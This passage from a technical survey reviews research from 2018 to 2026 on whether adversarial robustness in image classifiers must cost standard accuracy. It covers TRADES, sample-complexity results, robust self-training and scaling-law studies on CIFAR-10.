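None of these calculations conflicts with the theorem of Yang and colleagues. Normal distributions extend without limit, so the classes in these models always overlap, and in regression there is no gap between answers. If the classes did not overlap, neither a cubic perturbation ball nor a rare class would force a trade-off at small perturbation sizes.

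### Robust classifiers that are hard to compute

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, it may be too complex for the networks in use. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed problems in which simple classifiers face a trade-off and more complex ones do not. In one of them, each feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 40,000 features, their sum averages 800 for the label +1, with a standard deviation of about 200. A linear classifier that uses the sign of the sum is therefore right 99.997% of the time, and random noise of up to 0.5 in each feature hardly affects it. But when the label is +1, an attacker can make the classifier wrong by subtracting 0.5 from every feature, which lowers the sum by 20,000.

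A linear classifier can become more robust only by using fewer features. If it weights the features it uses equally, it is most robust when it uses just one, which is right 51% of the time. A nonlinear classifier can round every feature to 1 or −1 before adding them up. Rounding removes the perturbation, so this classifier's robust accuracy is also 99.997%.

Nakkiran's other construction can't be repaired as easily as by rounding. Let z be a random string of bits and let the label be g(z), where g is a function that no algorithm can predict much better than chance without taking exponentially long. The input consists of z and one extra number, which is 0 if the label is 0 and 0.1 if the label is 1. An ordinary classifier only has to read the extra number. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 can change that number to its other value, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z). The classes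 are well separated, because two different strings differ by 1 in at least one position. The distance classifier of Yang and colleagues would therefore be perfect, but nobody could run it in a reasonable time.

Some experiments suggest that complexity matters for real networks too. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with the strongest TRADES setting. The smaller network's standard accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training, while the larger network's was 99.6%, compared with 99.5%. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that networks with a weaker preference for simple functions resisted four gradient-based attacks better. However, a stronger preference could also help against an attack that uses only the network's output scores.

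### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, considered a different obstacle, which is that finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. They first showed that it need not take much data. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a number of examples roughly proportional to the logarithm of N is enough to find one that is nearly as good. For 2^1000 candidates, that number is roughly proportional to 1,000. But the method tests every candidate on those examples, which would take far too long.

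They then constructed a family of problems for which no fast method of a certain kind exists. In each problem, two classes are well separated along a few randomly chosen directions of a high-dimensional space. Averages, variances and many similar statistics look the same for both classes, so they do not reveal those directions. A simple linear classifier can still label ordinary inputs accurately, but it is not robust.

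The proof covers algorithms that learn only from statistical queries, that is, from approximate averages over the data. Many common methods fit this description, including gradient descent. In these problems, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to become robust to even a small perturbation, although a classifier robust to a large one exists. Bubeck and colleagues believe that other algorithms would also fail but could not prove it. (Their introduction uses the true-label notion and their formal definitions use the stability notion.)

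Both of these hardness results concern artificial problems, and neither shows that recognising photographs is hard in the same way. People seem to recognise photographs robustly, which Nakkiran takes as a reason to believe robust classifiers exist. Training can also fail on much easier problems. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), the data contain both simple and more complex features. When the perturbation was small enough for the simple features to suffice, adversarial training produced a robust network that ignored the complex ones. When robustness required both kinds, a perfect classifier existed, but adversarial training did no better than guessing.

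### Perturbations that leave the data

Stutz and colleagues argued that accuracy and robustness depend on a classifier's behaviour on different inputs. They assumed that natural images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Standard accuracy depends only on predictions for images on this surface, whereas an ordinary attack may move an image off it.

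To test this, they generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of size. Because they knew exactly how each image was made, they could search for the point on the manifold nearest to an adversarial example. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold. They found the same pattern for EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they had to estimate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

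They also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold, by changing the inputs of a generative model instead of the pixels. These were considerably harder to find, and the changes looked meaningful, such as an eight losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. Stutz and colleagues regard these examples as ordinary errors that a random test might also have found, and report that training on them improves standard accuracy. The distinction between examples on and off the manifold helps explain why researchers had reported opposite relationships between accuracy and robustness. On the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the attack stayed on the manifold, so fewer errors meant greater robustness. A classifier's accuracy does not directly limit its predictions off the manifold.

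The evidence for real images depends on how well the generative model and the nearest neighbours approximate the manifold, and some of the generated letters were visibly malformed. Stutz and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 with the same network design. They report that more data improved standard accuracy without reducing robustness to ordinary attacks, and conclude that a network can be both accurate and robust with enough training data.

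## 2018 to 2026: the accuracy cost measured in trained classifiers

An experiment can show that a particular robust training method makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Testing whether the loss shrinks with more data or larger networks requires training and comparing many networks. Neither kind of experiment can prove that some loss is unavoidable, because an untried method might do better.

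### Early measurements

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues used a wide network that labelled 95.2% of the test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a loss of about 8 percentage points. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network labelled 45.8% correctly. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

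Part of the accuracy loss came from the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. The worst-case loss fell as the networks got larger. The researchers concluded that a boundary that avoids all the perturbation balls is more complicated than one that only separates the images, and so needs a larger network.

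Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 networks for ImageNet, from AlexNet, which labels 56.9% of images correctly, to NASNet, which labels 82.7%. These were ordinary networks, so the study was about whether more accurate networks are more fragile, not about what robust training costs. For each network, they took the correctly labelled images from a common set of 1,000 and searched for the smallest change that would produce a randomly chosen wrong label. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the average ℓ∞ distance roughly followed the line

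distance = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy)

Halving the error rate therefore reduces the distance by about 0.02. The line gives 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet.

Su and colleagues repeated the attack, this time targeting the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, and again found that more accurate networks were more fragile. In 96.6% of these cases, the target was far from the true class in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. This suggests that the trend is not due only to accurate networks distinguishing very similar classes, such as breeds of dog.

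The line is weak evidence of a trade-off, however, because they fitted it to only six of the 18 networks, chosen because no other network was both more accurate and more robust. Among networks chosen this way, the more accurate ones must be less robust, regardless of how the other 12 perform. Some of those 12 do not follow the pattern. One small MobileNet had an accuracy of only 59.1% but was among the easiest to attack, and deeper ResNets were both more accurate and slightly more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than shallower ones. The line also reaches a distance of zero at an accuracy of about 88%, so it cannot hold above that accuracy.

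### TRADES

Adversarial training has no setting that lets a designer favour one kind of accuracy over the other. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one in their method TRADES. They started from the division of robust error into standard errors and correctly labelled inputs near the decision boundary, and gave each part its own term. If f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, TRADES chooses the parameters that minimise the average over (x, y) of

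L(f(x), y) + w · [ the maximum of L(f(x), f(z)) over all z in B(x) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second is large if the prediction changes somewhere in the ball, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The weight w sets how much such changes matter. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.)

TRADES uses PGD to find the worst z, starting from x plus a little random noise. If the attack started at x itself, the two predictions would be identical, so the second term would be at its minimum, its gradient would be zero and the attack would never move.

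For two-class problems, Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible standard error. The bound replaces both error counts with losses that have useful gradients, because a count jumps when a prediction changes and gives training no gradient to follow. They also proved that no better bound of this kind holds for all data. In a test on the digits one and three, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007.

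To show why a designer might need the weight w, they divided the line from 0 to 1 into stripes as wide as the perturbation size, with alternating labels. As in Chowdhury and Urner's example with two data points, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a standard error of 0 and a stability risk of 1, while a constant classifier has 1/2 for both. Adding the standard error to w times the share of inputs near the boundary gives w for the Bayes-optimal classifier and 1/2 for the constant one, so the constant classifier has the lower total when w is above 1/2. This conflict, too, depends on perturbations that change the true label.

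The next table shows how the weight affected networks trained on real images, with ℓ∞ limits of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

| Weight w | CIFAR-10: standard accuracy | CIFAR-10: under attack | MNIST: standard accuracy | MNIST: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 99.4% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
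| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, as the weight increases, each point of accuracy gained under attack comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 1.

A larger network trained with TRADES did better. With a weight of 6, it had 84.9% standard accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack. With a weight of 1, it had 88.6% and 49.1%, both higher than the 87.3% and 47.0% that Zhang and colleagues give for adversarial training, so some of the earlier loss was due to the training method. But a network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.3% standard accuracy, nearly 7 points higher than the more accurate TRADES network.

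### Robust learning can need more examples

Another possible explanation was too little training data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that, under attack, correctly labelled nearly all its training images but only 47% of the test images. They argued that 50,000 training images might be enough to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one, and proved such a difference for one problem.

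In a simple version of their problem, each input has 10,000 features. Each feature has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the learner does not know which class has which mean. The standard deviation is 5, so a single feature is weak evidence of the class. The learner reverses the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier.

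| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | about 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

After training on one example, each weight consists of a signal of size 1 and random noise about five times as large. On a new input, most of this noise cancels out, but an attacker who changes each input coordinate according to the sign of its weight makes the noise add up. Averaging more examples reduces the noise, so the attacker gains less.

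Schmidt and colleagues proved that this limitation applies to every learning algorithm. They let the standard deviation grow with the number of features d, but slowly enough that one example still gives a standard accuracy of 99%. A robust classifier then needs a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d, where ε is the perturbation size. With fewer examples than this, up to a logarithmic factor, any algorithm has a robust error of about one half. In the proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of each class mean from the training examples and subtracts it from that class's inputs. The two classes then can't be told apart using the training data. When there are few examples, the estimated means are close enough to zero for the attack to stay within the perturbation limit.

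The amount of training data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly 1 or −1, rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1, as in Nakkiran's construction, and one training example is again enough. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

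These results help explain why accuracy under attack was so low on CIFAR-10. However, the classifiers in the example stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so the results do not explain why standard accuracy fell.

### How correct training data can increase the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that a shortage of data can also cause robust training to lower standard accuracy, even though the perturbed examples it adds have correct answers. They studied linear regression problems in which a predictor with no standard or robust error exists.

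Their smallest case has three features. The correct answer is the first feature plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest norm, (0, 0, 1). A perturbed example, (1, 1, 0), is then added to the training data. Its correct answer is also 1, so the first two weights must add up to 1. The smallest norm comes from splitting this equally, which gives (½, ½, 1).

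The new example halves the error in the first weight, from 1 to ½, but creates an error of ½ in the second weight, which was correct before. If the features are independent with means of zero, each squared error in a weight counts in proportion to the variance of its feature. With variances of 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to

¼ · 1 + ¼ · 10 = 2.75

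If both variances were 1, the error would fall to 0.5. Here, adding the perturbed example increases the error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first. The perturbed example is correct, but the two examples don't determine all the weights, and the learner's preference for small weights leads to a poor choice. One more example, (0, 1, 0) with the answer 0, would determine all the weights and remove the error, so the loss of accuracy seen with two examples is avoidable.

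Raghunathan and colleagues gave another example, in which the true function is a staircase. A curve fitted to a few ordinary points is almost a straight line and follows the overall slope well. Adding perturbed copies of the points forces the curve to be flat around each point, and to stay smooth it swings far from the staircase where there are few data. They suggested that a neural network may likewise fit the overall pattern less well when it has to fit local detail.

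On CIFAR-10, they found that the difference in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. They suggested that the difference might disappear with unlimited data. The trend supports the claim that more data reduce the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the loss would fall to zero.

### Adding unlabelled images

Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, uses unlabelled images. Researchers first train an ordinary network on the labelled images and use it to label the others. They then train a new network robustly on both sets. The ordinary network's labels are mostly correct, so the new network has many more images from which to learn accurate predictions.

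In the three-feature example, suppose unlabelled inputs are plentiful. Robust self-training allows only weights that fit the labelled example and give the same prediction under the perturbation, so the third weight must be 1 and the first two must add to 1. Of these, it selects the ones whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary predictor's. The second feature varies much more than the first, so putting weight on it changes the predictions more, and the method therefore puts most of the weight on the first feature.

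| Training | Weights | Average squared error | Answer changes under the perturbation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | Yes |
| With the perturbed example | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | No |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | No |

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in regression problems of this kind, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary predictor, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data, answers without noise, and perturbations that never change the correct answer.

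The experiments on photographs used 500,000 unlabelled images in addition to the CIFAR-10 training set. Carmon and colleagues had collected these images in 2019 and combined self-training with TRADES. All the networks in this table have the same design, and the attack takes 20 steps with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images? | Standard accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
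| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points for adversarial training, and by 5.7 and 7.7 points for TRADES. They also helped the ordinary network. Measured against an ordinary network trained on the same images, the loss in standard accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES.

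The loss also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size, adversarial training raised standard accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%. Rotations and shifts resemble differences between ordinary photographs, so training on them can also help with unperturbed images.

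### When more data widen the gap

Tsipras and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite trend, with adversarial training reducing accuracy more as the number of images grew. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min and colleagues, 2020) studies how the number of training examples affects a robust model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and cites an earlier proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

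Raghunathan and colleagues report that the accuracy gap between robust and standard classifiers depends on the strength of the attacker. If the perturbations are too weak to change the correct label, the gap first grows and then shrinks as training data increases, and it vanishes with unlimited data. Perturbations strong enough to change the correct label leave a gap however much data there is.

Under a weak attacker, the accuracy gap starts at zero because both models can only guess without data. If the ordinary model then learns faster, the gap grows, and it closes again when the robust model catches up. Tsipras and colleagues may have observed the growing part of this curve, and Raghunathan and colleagues the shrinking part. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to a strong attacker, since its attack changes most of the correct labels.

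This explanation removes the contradiction, but nobody has confirmed it for photographs. Both groups used CIFAR-10, so the gap should change with the number of images in the same way in both experiments, unless the networks, training settings or perturbation sizes made a difference. Min and colleagues tested their predictions only on simulated data.

### Generated images and larger networks

Later researchers replaced collections of unlabelled photographs with images from generative models, which can supply as many as training requires. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using the TRADES loss with a weight of 5. They compared generators by FID, which measures how much generated images differ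 statistically from real ones and is zero for a perfect match.

They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images from the size of the network and the data. For a perfect generator, the simplest is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited perfect data. With good generated images, the formula recommends increasing N and D at about the same rate.

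By this standard, the best earlier network was too large for its training data. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more images and raised accuracy under attack from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their best network, trained on 500 million images (counting repeats), some of them real, reached 93.7% standard accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack. A network trained only on generated images reached 93.3% and 71.7%.

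They measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, also uses AutoAttack, and its best figure for CIFAR-10 at this perturbation size was about 71% before their work. AutoAttack is stronger than the 20-step attacks in the earlier papers, so the older figures in the next table would probably be lower if measured with it.

| Year | Training | Standard accuracy | Under attack | Attack |
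|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step PGD |
| 2019 | TRADES, weight 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 20-step PGD |
| 2019 | Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% | 20-step PGD |
| 2024 | TRADES loss, generated images, larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |

The size of the remaining loss depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The 2024 network is 1.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network of 2017, but ordinary networks had also improved by 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 that year at about 100%, which makes the loss about 6 points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of robust training, because the networks differ in design and training data.

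Adding data and enlarging the network also bring diminishing returns. The fitted formulas predict that accuracy under attack levels off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the best network they trained. By their estimate, 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time would need about 3,000 years. The prediction extends the formulas to nearly a billion times as much computation as any experiment used, and it assumes the same kind of network and training. It is good evidence that scaling these methods is impractical, but weak evidence of a limit on other methods. It also does not cover how much standard accuracy a very large robust network would lose.

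### Attacked images that people mislabel

To explore what might cause the predicted limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network mislabelled. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret pictures, labelled these images. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 44%. If the people had also been right about the 7,371 attacked images that the network labelled correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

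They classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original object. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. One perturbed picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the labellers. Other invalid images showed no clear object.

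| Images | Network's accuracy under attack | Estimated human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| Without the 727 invalid images | 79.5% | 96.5% |

The human figure may match the predicted limit partly by coincidence. Three labellers from one research team are a small sample, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to recognise even before an attack. The labellers were about 25% more accurate on the unperturbed versions of the same images, so they still mislabelled more than a tenth of them. The attack also targeted the network, and perturbations designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

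Even so, the study weakens an assumption behind much of the earlier debate. Raghunathan and colleagues had argued that human vision proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists, because people can't perceive small perturbations. At 8/255, the perturbations seem to be imperceptible for most CIFAR-10 images but not all. The attacks on ordinary networks that made this perturbation size standard rarely produce the exceptions. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily, which may explain why the problem became visible only as networks improved.

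Because the benchmark uses the stability notion of robustness, the invalid images limit how robust a classifier can appear if it labels images as people do. They do not prove that robustness must reduce standard accuracy, since a classifier can be both accurate and robust in this sense if the classes are far enough apart.

Training on invalid images could still reduce standard accuracy. If an attack turns a training picture of a horse into something that looks like another animal, adversarial training teaches the network to call it a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid images, but they did not measure how much these images reduce standard accuracy. One way to measure this would be to train networks with and without those images and compare them.
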